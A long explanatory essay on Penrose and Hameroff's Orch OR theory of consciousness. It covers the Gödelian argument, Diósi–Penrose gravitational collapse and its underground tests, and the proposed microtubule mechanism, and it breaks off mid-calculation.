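# Orchestrated Objective Reduction: Penrose and Hameroff's Quantum Theory of Consciousness

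## Where the theory came from and why it asks for non-computable physics

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. They published it between 1994 and 1996 and restated it with revisions in *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014). They propose that quantum computations run in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside the brain's neurons, and that gravity ends each computation by forcing its quantum state to settle on one outcome. They consider each of these events a moment of awareness or choice, and Penrose also holds that the events let people understand things no computer can. "Objective reduction" is Penrose's name for a quantum state settling by itself, without an observer, and "orchestrated" refers to the biology that supposedly prepares these events. Most scientists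 and philosophers think instead that consciousness emerges from computation among neurons signalling across synapses.

### The ideas the theory combines

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more alternatives, such as two positions of one particle. Left alone, a superposition changes smoothly and predictably under Schrödinger's equation. When someone measures the particle's position, they find it in one place, and quantum theory gives only the probability of each result. Physicists call this change collapse, or reduction. They don't agree on when it happens, and some deny that it happens at all.

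Decoherence is a different process, and much of the later argument about the brain depends on it. Air molecules, heat and stray light constantly interact with any object that is not isolated from them. As the object becomes entangled with these surroundings, its alternatives stop interfering with one another and any quantum computation in it fails. Decoherence does not by itself pick one alternative. Engineers keep many quantum computers extremely cold to limit decoherence, which is why a warm, wet brain seems a poor place for quantum computation.

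A problem is computable if some fixed step-by-step procedure answers every instance of it correctly, however long that takes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some problems are non-computable, such as determining, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. "Non-computable" is therefore a stronger claim than "very hard". It also doesn't mean "random", and letting a program make random choices would not enable it to solve Turing's problem.

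Microtubules are hollow cylinders, 25 nanometres wide, made of a two-part protein called tubulin that is usually stacked in 13 columns. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. The established roles of microtubules include holding cells in shape, pulling chromosomes apart when cells divide, and serving as tracks along which motor proteins carry cargo. When biologists objected that the purpose of microtubules was therefore already known, Penrose replied that a structure can have more than one use, just as elephants also pick things up with their noses.

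### How the two halves met

Penrose came to the subject through logic. As a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, he sat in on a course that covered Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Penrose (1996) recalls that until then his outlook had been close to what people now call strong AI, the view that having a mind is just a matter of running the right program. Gödel's theorem persuaded him that human reason can go beyond any fixed set of rules it has grounds to trust. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he presented this argument to general readers and combined it with a conjecture from physics, that wave function collapse is a real process connected to gravity. He had no candidate for a brain structure where such a process might matter.

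Hameroff had a candidate structure, the microtubule, but no theory of how it could produce consciousness. His autobiographical page *Orch OR* describes how he worked in a cancer laboratory in the early 1970s and wondered whether the microtubules that sort chromosomes might process information. He then trained as an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, where the head of department convinced him that the best way to understand consciousness was to learn how anaesthetic gases block it while sparing other brain activity. In 1982 he and Richard Watt suggested that tubulins could represent information by their shape and charge distribution, so that the wall of a microtubule would work as a grid of logic switches. His book *Ultimate Computing* (1987) even suggested that consciousness might be downloaded into arrays of microtubules. When someone asked him how this processing would explain consciousness,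 he admitted that he did not know, and the questioner told him to read Penrose.

The collaboration was odd because Hameroff had spent years arguing that microtubules act as computers inside cells, while Penrose had argued that the mind is not a computer. They could agree only if microtubules did something more than compute.

Penrose wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) alone. Its first part defends the Gödel argument at length, and its second part proposes new physics, with microtubules as the likely site. He and Hameroff presented the model called Orch OR in two joint papers of 1995–96, "Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules" and "Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections". When the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the model as Penrose's, Penrose and Hameroff replied together, saying that both of them had put it forward.

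### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's route from logic to physics runs as follows.

1. Take any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply, with enough arithmetic in it. Gödel proved that there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.
2. Mathematicians who know that the system is sound can see that the sentence is true. So no system that they could know to be theirs, and to be sound, captures everything they can establish.
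3. Mathematical understanding is therefore not computation.
4. Mathematicians are physical objects, so some physical process in their brains is non-computable.
5. The known laws of physics leave room for such a process in only one place at the right scale, which is collapse.

The mathematics behind this is solid. In Turing's version, C(q, n) is the run of program number q on input n. Suppose that A is a sound procedure for certifying that runs never stop, meaning that if A halts when given q and n, then C(q, n) never stops. When both inputs are the same number, A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is itself one of the numbered programs, say number k, and A(n, n) is the same run as C(k, n) for every n. When n equals k, A(k, k) is therefore the same run as C(k, k). If that run stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So the run never stops, and A cannot certify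 this, but anyone who knows that A is sound can conclude it.

Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a claim that a specified computation never stops. He first draws the modest conclusion that mathematicians do not establish the truth of P-sentences by a "knowably sound algorithm". He points out that none of the nine critics disputed this. They disputed his further inference that mathematicians use no algorithm at all.

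The philosopher Hilary Putnam, reviewing *Shadows*, objected that a program might match everything mathematicians can do and yet be too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. Gödel's theorem would hold for that program, but nobody could use the theorem to outdo the program without knowing that it is sound. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995) points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that ordinary arithmetic already proves that if a system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. A computer can therefore prove that conditional as well as any person, so any advantage the mathematician has must lie entirely in knowing that the system is consistent.

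Gödel was more careful than Penrose here. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The logician George Boolos thought even this conclusion was premature, because it is far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a machine.

Penrose accepts that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but argues that it is very implausible. Such an algorithm would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and those questions played no part in our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand. That may well be right, but it is no reason to think the capacity is non-computable, because a computable general-purpose reasoner that evolved for hunting and social life could also turn out to be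 good at set theory.

Penrose argues that even if a robot mathematician were too opaque to understand, its makers would know the procedures that produced it, such as neural networks or simulated evolution, and could in principle use them to construct the formal system that its beliefs amount to. *Shadows* presents the argument as a dialogue between a robot and its human maker, which Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, describes as a summary of some 200 surrounding pages. The robot works through the argument, concludes that only a divine algorithm inserted by chance could account for its abilities, and goes mad. The argument's weakness is that even full knowledge of how the robot was trained would not establish that it never errs.

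Human reasoning may also simply be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built an inconsistent theory of sets, and Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem became a standard example of a long-lasting mathematical error. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it would leave no unprovable truth for a mathematician to see. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, that he is concerned with what they can perceive in principle, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would be too. This answer defends an ideal of mathematical reasoning, but his conclusion about physics concerns the brains of actual mathematicians. Penrose acknowledges this difficulty, allowing that it may seem "not unreasonable" for computational beings to strive after a non-computable ideal. He then asks how they could have access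 to it, which is a fair question but not the proof his argument needs.

*Shadows* also contains a second argument. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found it more interesting than the first and said it had been widely ignored. It tries to avoid assuming that anyone knows which system they are. Suppose that F captures all my methods of proof. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F may be.

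The philosopher David Chalmers and Daryl McCullough objected to the assumption that a reasoner can trust its own soundness, which they argued produces a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Penrose answered by restricting the claims in question to P-sentences. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts all true P-sentences and no false ones, and that can reflect on its own reliability without paradox. That example works, but the reasoner in it is not a computer. A computer programmed to trust itself in the way the argument requires could go through the same steps and would wrongly conclude that it was not the program it was. So the argument distinguishes people from such a machine only if their trust in their own soundness is justified and the machine's is not, which is the point in dispute.

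Feferman himself found computational theories of mind extremely implausible, but he thought the Gödel argument did nothing to support that opinion. He also pointed out several technical errors by Penrose, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. Penrose conceded the errors and corrected the main one in later printings, and Feferman agreed that they did not defeat the argument by themselves. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it, though they do not all reject the same step.

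### From the mind to collapse

The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin objected that even if the argument had succeeded, it would have revealed nothing about physical law, because everything a person says or writes is finite and some program could produce any finite output, if only by storing it. Penrose replied that by this reasoning nobody could infer any physical theory from observations, which are also finite. He added that a table of stored answers to every possible line of questioning would be exponentially larger than the brain it imitated, and that whoever filled it in would need to understand the questions. I think Penrose has the stronger case, and that most readers would agree, at least if they grant that mathematicians have the ability he ascribes to them.

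The next question is which physical process could be non-computable. Hameroff and Penrose argue that neurons, as standard models describe them, do not qualify because they are algorithmic apart from random input. Penrose thinks the established laws of physics are algorithmic in the same way, except for collapse. Quantum mechanics has one rule for how a state evolves and another for how it collapses. The two are inconsistent, and he expects a deeper theory to replace both. Textbook collapse does not give him what he needs, because its outcomes are random and a random choice has no connection with mathematical truth. He needs a choice that is neither random nor computed. In his reply to the critics, he locates this choice in which of the superposed tubulin states results from collapse, not in when the collapse happens.

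Nobody has written down a rule for such choices. Penrose calls his reasons for expecting one "admittedly far from conclusive", and the collapse models most similar to his are purely random. His argument also requires more than non-computability. Logicians study imaginary machines with an "oracle", a black box that correctly answers whether any ordinary program stops. Gödel-style reasoning applies to those machines too, and to machines with stronger oracles, so Penrose concludes that the missing physics must go beyond what a whole hierarchy of them can do. This could reflect how mysterious understanding is, but it could equally mean that a premise is wrong, since the same reasoning seems to count against almost any exact rule for how a mind works.

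An argument by elimination is weak when the last remaining candidate is a theory that does not exist yet. But Penrose also thinks the conflict between smooth evolution and collapse in quantum mechanics requires new physics regardless of how minds work, so objective reduction could be correct even if the Gödel argument fails.

### What follows for artificial intelligence

Penrose was arguing against strong AI, but his claim goes further than denying that computers are conscious. In *Shadows* he holds that computation cannot even properly simulate the brain's action, so he also rejects the view that a computer might imitate a brain perfectly and still feel nothing. He repeats this in the 1996 reply, saying that non-computational physics will be needed "even to simulate the actions of a conscious being".

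Penrose wrote that a computer without genuine understanding will in most cases "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. He cited a set of chess problems that had separated people from machines almost completely, some of them easy for people and hard for machines and others the reverse. He also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently as the one in his dialogue, though language models now do.

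Mathematics is the harder test, and the one closest to Penrose's argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of as an ordinary paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

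None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it lies inside one fixed formal system. Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove every truth, but he did not show that a machine cannot find the proofs the system contains. Nor has Lean proved its own consistency. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false result, but that proof relies on set theory, so the grounds for trusting them lie outside the system, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect.

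The result does bear on Penrose's forecast about behaviour. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, the type of claim on which he rests his case. A blind search through all possible proofs would eventually find this one, but not in any practical amount of time. Feferman, who also thought that machines could not share in mathematical understanding, stressed that people find proofs by heuristics, insight and inspiration. A computer has now supplied much of whatever this proof required. A defender of Penrose can answer that Alpöge took part, that the AI had learned from human mathematics, and that one theorem, however famous, does not settle what computation can do in principle. These points are all true, but the forecast still looks much worse than it did in 1996.

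In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a real proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI's proof gives them no insight. Even if they are right about proof, this does not support Penrose's inference. He draws conclusions about the physics of mathematicians' brains from what mathematicians can visibly do. If computers can do the same things without understanding, explaining those abilities no longer requires non-computable physics.

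Orch OR claims both that consciousness requires some non-computable ability and that it depends on quantum properties of the physical system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to consciousness in digital machines, lists these claims separately, and someone could drop the first while keeping the second. They would then expect a computer to match any human performance but have no experience, because it lacked the right kind of collapse. This weaker theory does not rely on Gödel's theorem, but it does depend on whether gravity ends superpositions.

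## Gravitational collapse and its proposed link to experience

### The measurement problem

Physicists call the conflict between Schrödinger's equation and collapse the measurement problem. In the textbook theory, collapse happens only when someone measures the system, and a formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each result. In *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, Allori and Bricmont (2025) ask why measurements should have a law of their own and what happened before there were people to make them.

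Applying Schrödinger's equation to the measuring device creates a problem. The device is made of electrons, protons and neutrons, so the equation should cover it. But if a particle is in a superposition of "left" and "right" and the device interacts with it, the equation yields a superposition of a device reading "left" and a device reading "right", never a single reading. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated this with a boxed cat that dies if a radioactive atom decays. The equation puts the cat in a superposition of alive and dead, which he considered absurd.

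Physicists have proposed several responses to the measurement problem. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg treated the quantum state as a tool for predicting results. Hugh Everett kept Schrödinger's equation and dropped collapse, so in his theory every outcome happens in its own world. Decoherence alone does not solve the problem, because it leaves both the live cat and the dead cat in the quantum state. Allori and Bricmont favour the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave that never collapses. This theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so someone can take the measurement problem seriously without accepting collapse as a new physical process.

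Penrose accepts that collapse is a real physical process. He thinks Schrödinger's equation is an approximation that fails when a superposition involves enough displaced mass. His position is riskier and more testable than Bohm's because, if he is right, large isolated superpositions should end sooner than standard quantum mechanics predicts.

### The Diósi–Penrose rule

In general relativity, mass curves space-time. An object in a superposition of two places therefore brings with it a superposition of two slightly different space-times. Schrödinger's equation describes how a state changes with time, and for that the whole state needs a common notion of time passing. Two differently curved space-times do not provide one, since there is no exact way to match the points of one with the points of the other. Penrose expresses the mismatch as an uncertainty in the superposition's energy, E_G. In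 quantum theory an uncertain energy is typical of unstable things such as radioactive nuclei, which last for roughly ħ divided by the uncertainty. He expects the superposition to decay in the same way, after an average time

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The physicist Lajos Diósi had already reached a similar formula in the 1980s, starting from a limit on how sharply anyone can measure a Newtonian gravitational field.

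E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. To find it, one subtracts one distribution from the other at every point, which gives δρ, and then adds up the gravitational energy between all pairs of points. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, a paper that Diósi co-wrote, give it as

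E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′.

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant. Penrose's convention makes the result 8π times larger. If the two alternatives are the same rigid object in two positions, E_G is the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart against their mutual gravity, starting from complete overlap.

For a uniform ball of mass m and radius a, in two places much further apart than its width, this energy is about 6Gm²/5a. It grows with the square of the mass, so the collapse time depends strongly on size. A grain one thousandth of a millimetre in radius, with twice the density of water, should collapse in about 0.02 seconds. A grain of the same density with a tenth of that radius should last about half an hour.

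Hameroff and Penrose give two more extreme cases. An isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The figure for the cat doesn't seem to follow from their formula, which gives roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds for a uniform ball of about the cat's mass and size, but both times are too short for anyone to observe the cat in both states.

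The time τ is much like a half-life. It describes how quickly such superpositions decay on average, and any particular one may decay sooner or later. The physicist Jack Tuszynski and colleagues understandably questioned how anything so weak as E_G could affect a protein. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, E_G is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only sets how long the superposition lasts and does not have to push anything. This is consistent with the rest of the scheme, in which E_G is neither a force nor a supply of energy. A more awkward limitation is that the formula strictly applies to two alternatives that would each stay unchanged if left alone, and they concede that nobody yet has a version for warm systems like the brain.

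### What the environment does, and the rule that is missing

Few superpositions stay isolated, because a displaced particle soon disturbs the air or water around it, and those molecules become part of the same entangled state. Their total displaced mass is usually far greater than the particle's, so they supply most of E_G. When the surroundings collapse, the particle collapses with them, much sooner than it would have alone. The outcome is random for practical purposes because it depends on the uncontrolled details of those molecules. According to Hameroff and Penrose, this is why ordinary measurements show the randomness that textbooks describe, and why any non-random influence on the outcome would stay hidden.

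Orch OR therefore needs the brain's superpositions to be isolated from their environment. Otherwise, they would end too early for any useful computation, and noise would mask any non-computable influence.

But the theory does not specify what that influence is. The Diósi–Penrose rule concerns when a collapse happens, and in its current form even the exact moment is random. On which alternative survives, the 2014 paper says only that the reduction could select states "in accordance with some non-computational new physics", and it gives no equation for the selection.

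A suitable rule would have to choose between two space-times. Its choices would have to look random whenever the environment dominates, since experiments agree with the Born rule. It would also have to favour, at least sometimes, the brain states that go with correct mathematical judgments, and the formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G has no connection with correctness. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem depends far more on this rule than on the formula. In principle, well-isolated collapses should not be entirely random, but without an equation for the rule, nobody can predict the pattern.

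### The search under Gran Sasso

The best-known experimental test depends on how widely each particle's mass is assumed to be spread when calculating E_G. If all the mass were at a single point, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so a usable rule has to spread the mass over some width, R₀. A smaller R₀ means a larger E_G and a faster collapse. Diósi came to treat R₀ as a new constant for experiments to determine. Penrose takes it from the particles' own quantum spread, which leaves no constant to adjust.

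Diósi also wrote down an equation for how collapse proceeds, which Penrose has not done. In Diósi's equation, small random jolts act on every particle all the time, whether or not it is in a superposition. The jolts make charged particles radiate, so all matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays. The predicted emission rate rises with the square of the nuclear charge and falls with the cube of R₀. Physicists can look for this radiation without preparing a superposition.

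Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for it at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the mountain above cuts the flux of cosmic rays almost a millionfold. Their detector was a germanium crystal 8 centimetres wide and long. They surrounded it with 62 kilograms of very pure copper, added an outer shield of more copper and lead, and flushed the housing with nitrogen to keep out radon. In about 62 days of data from 2014 and 2015, they counted 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of the known radioactivity.

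They concluded that R₀ must be larger than 54 picometres (trillionths of a metre), with 95% probability. Penrose's choice of R₀, the quantum spread of the nuclei, is about 5 picometres in cold germanium. By their formula, a value that small would have produced some 140,000 events, so the modest surplus over the simulation hardly matters. The experiment clearly excludes Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's R₀.

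Two later searches have raised the limit. The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, reached about 87 picometres in 2022, a figure that includes a later correction and uses the same convention. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) set the strongest limit in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*. They searched for lower-energy X-rays using a dark-matter detector with several tonnes of liquid xenon, also at Gran Sasso. At those energies, radiation from electrons partly cancels radiation from nuclei, and they were the first to allow for this. They found no significant excess, which puts R₀ above 450 picometres at 95% confidence.

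Diósi's version survives if R₀ is larger still, but if R₀ is too large, collapse becomes too slow to give everyday objects definite positions. Figurato, Dirindin and colleagues (2024) looked for this upper limit in *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model* and found that some large systems do not collapse effectively in the model at all. With a looser requirement, they put the limit at roughly a tenth of a millimetre. They called this figure somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves a wide range of values to test.

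### What the result means for Orch OR

A larger R₀ can keep Diósi's equation consistent with experiment, but it creates a problem for Orch OR. Each bit of displaced matter then contributes less to E_G, so the brain must put more matter into superposition for collapse to happen in time for a conscious moment. In *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues (2022) used the Gran Sasso limit to calculate how much more. They judged Orch OR, when based on the simplest kind of gravitational collapse, "highly implausible" in every case they analysed.

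Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes the two main cases. In the first, which Penrose prefers, the alternatives differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, and a collapse within 25 milliseconds would take around a thousand times more tubulin than the brain contains. In the second, whole proteins shift by about 3 nanometres. The brain has enough tubulin for that but would have to hold a superposition far beyond any achieved in the laboratory. The newer xenon limit makes both cases harder to defend.

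The philosopher Kelvin McQueen accepts the calculation but denies that it refutes the version of Orch OR that Penrose and Hameroff hold. McQueen (2023), *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, points out that nobody had advocated the refuted combination. In Diósi's equation, collapse is gradual and jolts the particle. Penrose holds that collapse is instantaneous and retroactive, so that once it has happened, the particle has been in roughly one place all along. The particle never makes a sudden jump, so nothing makes it radiate. Penrose (2026), *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, continues to develop this idea and argues that it requires a distinction between "Quantum Reality" and the more familiar "Classical Reality". Penrose has also speculated that retroactivity might make collapse non-computable, but no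 equation yet describes how.

Curceanu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original search, agree with McQueen on the main point. They write that the experiment did not test the formula for τ, because the formula by itself predicts no radiation. They also allow for variants of Diósi's equation in which the jolts contain few high frequencies. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) presents a gravitational model without random jolts or radiation. However, Quanta Magazine's *Experiments Spell Doom for Decades-Old Explanation of Quantum Weirdness* reports an argument by Sandro Donadi and Angelo Bassi that any model of dynamical spontaneous collapse should produce radiation. It is hard to judge whether this argument covers Penrose's retroactive version, since he has not specified its dynamics.

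Headlines have often omitted this distinction. Musser (2020), in *One of quantum physics' greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, presents the Gran Sasso result as making gravity an unlikely cause of collapse. Dumé (2020), in *Physicists place fresh limits on gravity's role in wavefunction collapse*, instead quotes Donadi as calling it "premature to dismiss gravity's role at this stage". Penrose's version has not been refuted, largely because it is less developed than the one that failed. McQueen answers that existing collapse equations have their own problems, including a conflict with relativity, so it is reasonable to wait for better concepts. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but it gives no reason to believe Penrose's version is correct.

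### Direct tests

A direct test would put a fairly heavy object into a superposition, isolate it from its surroundings and see whether the superposition collapses in the predicted time. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror of about a billionth of a gram, whose superposition should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose also suggested a crystal cube 10 micrometres across, displaced by the width of a nucleus for seconds or minutes.

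Superpositions that combine large mass, wide separation and long duration are difficult to create. Donadi and colleagues listed the records as of 2021. Physicists had put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but atoms are far too light. They had put large molecules into superpositions hundreds of nanometres wide, but these were still too light. They had made about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms vibrate in a joint superposition, but it lasted only about a trillionth of a second.

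*Decoherence-free measurement of wavefunction collapse with interferometers in quantum superpositions* (2025) calculates what the rules of Diósi and Penrose each predict for an experiment in which the interferometers themselves are in superposition. Penrose is working with the physicists Ivette Fuentes and Philippe Bouyer on a test with clouds of ultracold atoms, which they expect to take about five years once funded. In October 2026 Curceanu and colleagues wrote that a direct test still required better laboratory techniques. So no experiment has yet shown gravity ending a superposition, or a superposition lasting longer than Penrose's formula allows.

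### From collapse to experience

Orch OR adds to this physics the claim that every objective reduction in the universe comes with a tiny flicker of experience, which Hameroff and Penrose call proto-conscious. When a speck of dust in superposition collapses along with the air around it, the flicker has no content and belongs to no one. They call a collapse conscious only if it is orchestrated, meaning that the superposition belongs to an organised system that processes information and stays isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself. They treat the flickers as a basic feature of space-time, perhaps as fundamental as mass or electric charge.

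This reverses the suggestion, made by Eugene Wigner and some other physicists, that a conscious observer causes collapse, so that Schrödinger's cat would stay both alive and dead until someone looked. In Orch OR, the cat collapses by itself almost at once, and the collapse either produces consciousness or is consciousness. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp seem to have missed this when they asked where in an observer's brain the reduction would occur while the observer watched a cat in both states. Hameroff and Penrose answered that the cat would already be in a single state. One advantage of the reversal is that physics no longer depends on minds. But it also makes proto-consciousness very hard to test, because no instrument could distinguish a collapse with a flicker of experience from one without it.

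David Chalmers's objection applies to any attempt to explain consciousness with new physics. A physical theory describes what things do and how they affect one another, and however strange the theory is, one can still ask why any of that is felt. Ma and Wang (2026) apply this objection to Orch OR in *Quantum theories of consciousness*. They ask which collapses in microtubules would correspond to the redness of red, and why a series of separate collapses should feel like a continuous stream. They find no rule in the theory that leads from a quantum state to a particular experience.

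Hameroff and Penrose can reply that they never tried to derive experience from something else, since they treat it as a basic part of nature. This avoids Chalmers's question but raises another, which philosophers call the combination problem. If the world is full of brief, meaningless moments of experience, how do some of them combine into a single mind that sees, hears and remembers at once?

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest thinks a quantum theory has an advantage in explaining the unity of experience. Ordinary neurons, however well connected, remain many separate things that affect one another, whereas in an entangled system only the whole has a complete state of its own. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, identifies the unity of experience with the unity of such a state. He notes that Chalmers considered this the most promising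 solution to the combination problem but despaired of finding a plausible basis for it in the brain.

Wiest also wants to show that experience does something, because otherwise evolution could not have favoured it. A unified quantum state might help an animal act on its whole situation at once, or remember more. In a standard model of memory, a network of 100 neurons can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns, but Wiest cites a quantum design whose capacity grows exponentially. If the conscious experience is identical to the quantum state, it has all the effects that the state has.

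The argument about unity is the stronger of the two because it is based on entanglement, a physical property that ordinary networks lack and that resembles something people notice in their own experience. But entanglement is common, and most of it presumably belongs to no mind, so Wiest still needs Orch OR's conditions about isolation and organisation to say where one mind stops. The argument about causal power relies more heavily on its premise that the state and the experience are identical. A better memory would help an animal whether or not it felt like anything, so only someone who already accepts that premise would attribute the benefit to experience. Ma and Wang grant that Wiest's proposal improves the theory's account of unity and causation, but they think it depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions and doesn't explain the specific quality of experiences.

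Neither of Wiest's arguments depends on gravity. Both would be just as strong if the Diósi–Penrose rule were false, as long as the living brain contained a large entangled state.

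## How microtubules are supposed to produce a conscious moment

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, the branches that lead into its cell body. It adds these signals up, and if the total passes a threshold it fires, sending an electrical pulse down its axon to other neurons. Hameroff and Penrose think consciousness occurs while the neuron is adding up its signals, a stage called integration, and that firing then carries the result into behaviour. They point out that 40 Hz "gamma" waves, which they consider the best measurable sign of consciousness, come from dendrites and cell bodies and not from pulses in axons. The microtubules in dendrites and cell bodies are also different. They are short, point both ways and form networks with other proteins, while those in axons run continuously and all point the same way. Protein caps keep the short microtubules from falling apart, so they could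 store information for a long time.

### One event from input to firing

A conscious event begins when a signal at a synapse lets calcium into the dendrite, where it activates an enzyme called CaMKII. The enzyme has two sets of six leg-like parts, whose spacing matches the hexagonal pattern of tubulins in the microtubule wall. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the enzyme writes information into the wall by attaching phosphate groups to up to six tubulins. Up to this point the process is classical, meaning that each tubulin is in one definite state.

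The tubulins then enter superpositions of two states while remaining isolated from their surroundings. Each one affects its six neighbours, so they become entangled, and the whole pattern evolves under Schrödinger's equation. At this stage the system resembles a quantum computer, which stores information in qubits, units that can be in a superposition of 0 and 1.

Hameroff and Penrose propose that entanglement spreads between neurons through gap junctions, protein channels that join the interiors of neighbouring neurons and help synchronise their electrical activity. The microtubules of many thousands of neurons would then share one quantum state. The two list this among the theory's untested predictions. Open gap junctions let ions and small molecules through, but entangling a protein in one cell with a protein in the next would require much more than that.

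As more tubulins join the superposition, E_G grows and the expected time to collapse, ħ/E_G, gets shorter. Once the superposition has lasted about that long, it collapses everywhere at once. Each tubulin settles into one state, and the person has one moment of experience.

The selected states then help to determine whether the neurons fire. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings by Björn Naundorf and colleagues as a sign that something inside the cell has this influence. The recordings showed that the firing threshold of neurons in living brains varies from one pulse to the next. That isn't strong evidence for microtubules, because the threshold also depends on the cell's recent voltage. The selected states are also meant to store memories and to guide the motor proteins that carry supplies to synapses. New input then arrives and the cycle repeats, perhaps 40 times a second.

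The theory is called "orchestrated" because input is supposed to shape the superposition, but this is its least developed step. Sergi, Messina and colleagues are sympathetic to Orch OR, but in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) they found no theoretical or computational study of how synapses, membrane voltages or calcium would guide the lattice's quantum state. They propose equations in which a quantum system and its classical surroundings affect each other, and think these could be used for simulations. But in such equations even a weak connection between the two parts creates correlations between them, whereas Orch OR needs the quantum part to stay isolated. Hameroff and Penrose avoid the problem by letting input act only during classical phases, so nothing outside the microtubules can steer the computation once it is under way.

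### What changed between the 1990s and 2014

The outline of this sequence has stayed much the same since the 1990s, but several of its parts have not.

| | 1990s version | 2014 version |
|---|---|---|
| A tubulin's two states | Two shapes of the protein, linked to shifts of its electrons | Two directions of an electric or magnetic dipole, with almost no change of shape |
| The qubit | One tubulin | A helical path of dipoles through many tubulins |
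| Time before collapse | Up to about 500 ms | 10 to 500 ms, or about 10⁻⁸ s with beats |
| Source of brain rhythms | Repeated collapses | Repeated collapses, or beats between faster vibrations |

The 500-millisecond figure was an example of how long the tubulins might have to stay coherent. It comes from a 1996 paper's abstract, which the blog post *Here I found out what Orch-OR is* (2011) reproduces.

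A dipole is a separation of positive and negative charge, or the magnetic equivalent. In the newer version of the theory, the dipoles belong to tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine, amino acids with aromatic rings, whose electrons spread around the ring instead of staying with one atom. Hameroff and Penrose count 32 of these rings in each tubulin, most of them within a nanometre or two of another, in oily regions that keep water out. They think the rings line up into paths that wind around the microtubule. The dipoles along a path could all point up, all point down, or be in a superposition of both.

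### How many tubulins a conscious moment takes

Even a dipole has to move some mass, or E_G would be zero and gravity would never end the superposition. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that shifting an electron by a nanometre moves a nearby carbon nucleus by about 2.5 femtometres (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m), which is roughly the nucleus's own size. They also considered treating the protein as a smooth blob, or counting each proton and neutron separately, but judged that whole nuclei would matter most. For one displaced carbon nucleus of mass m and radius a, which they also take as 2.5 femtometres, the energy is

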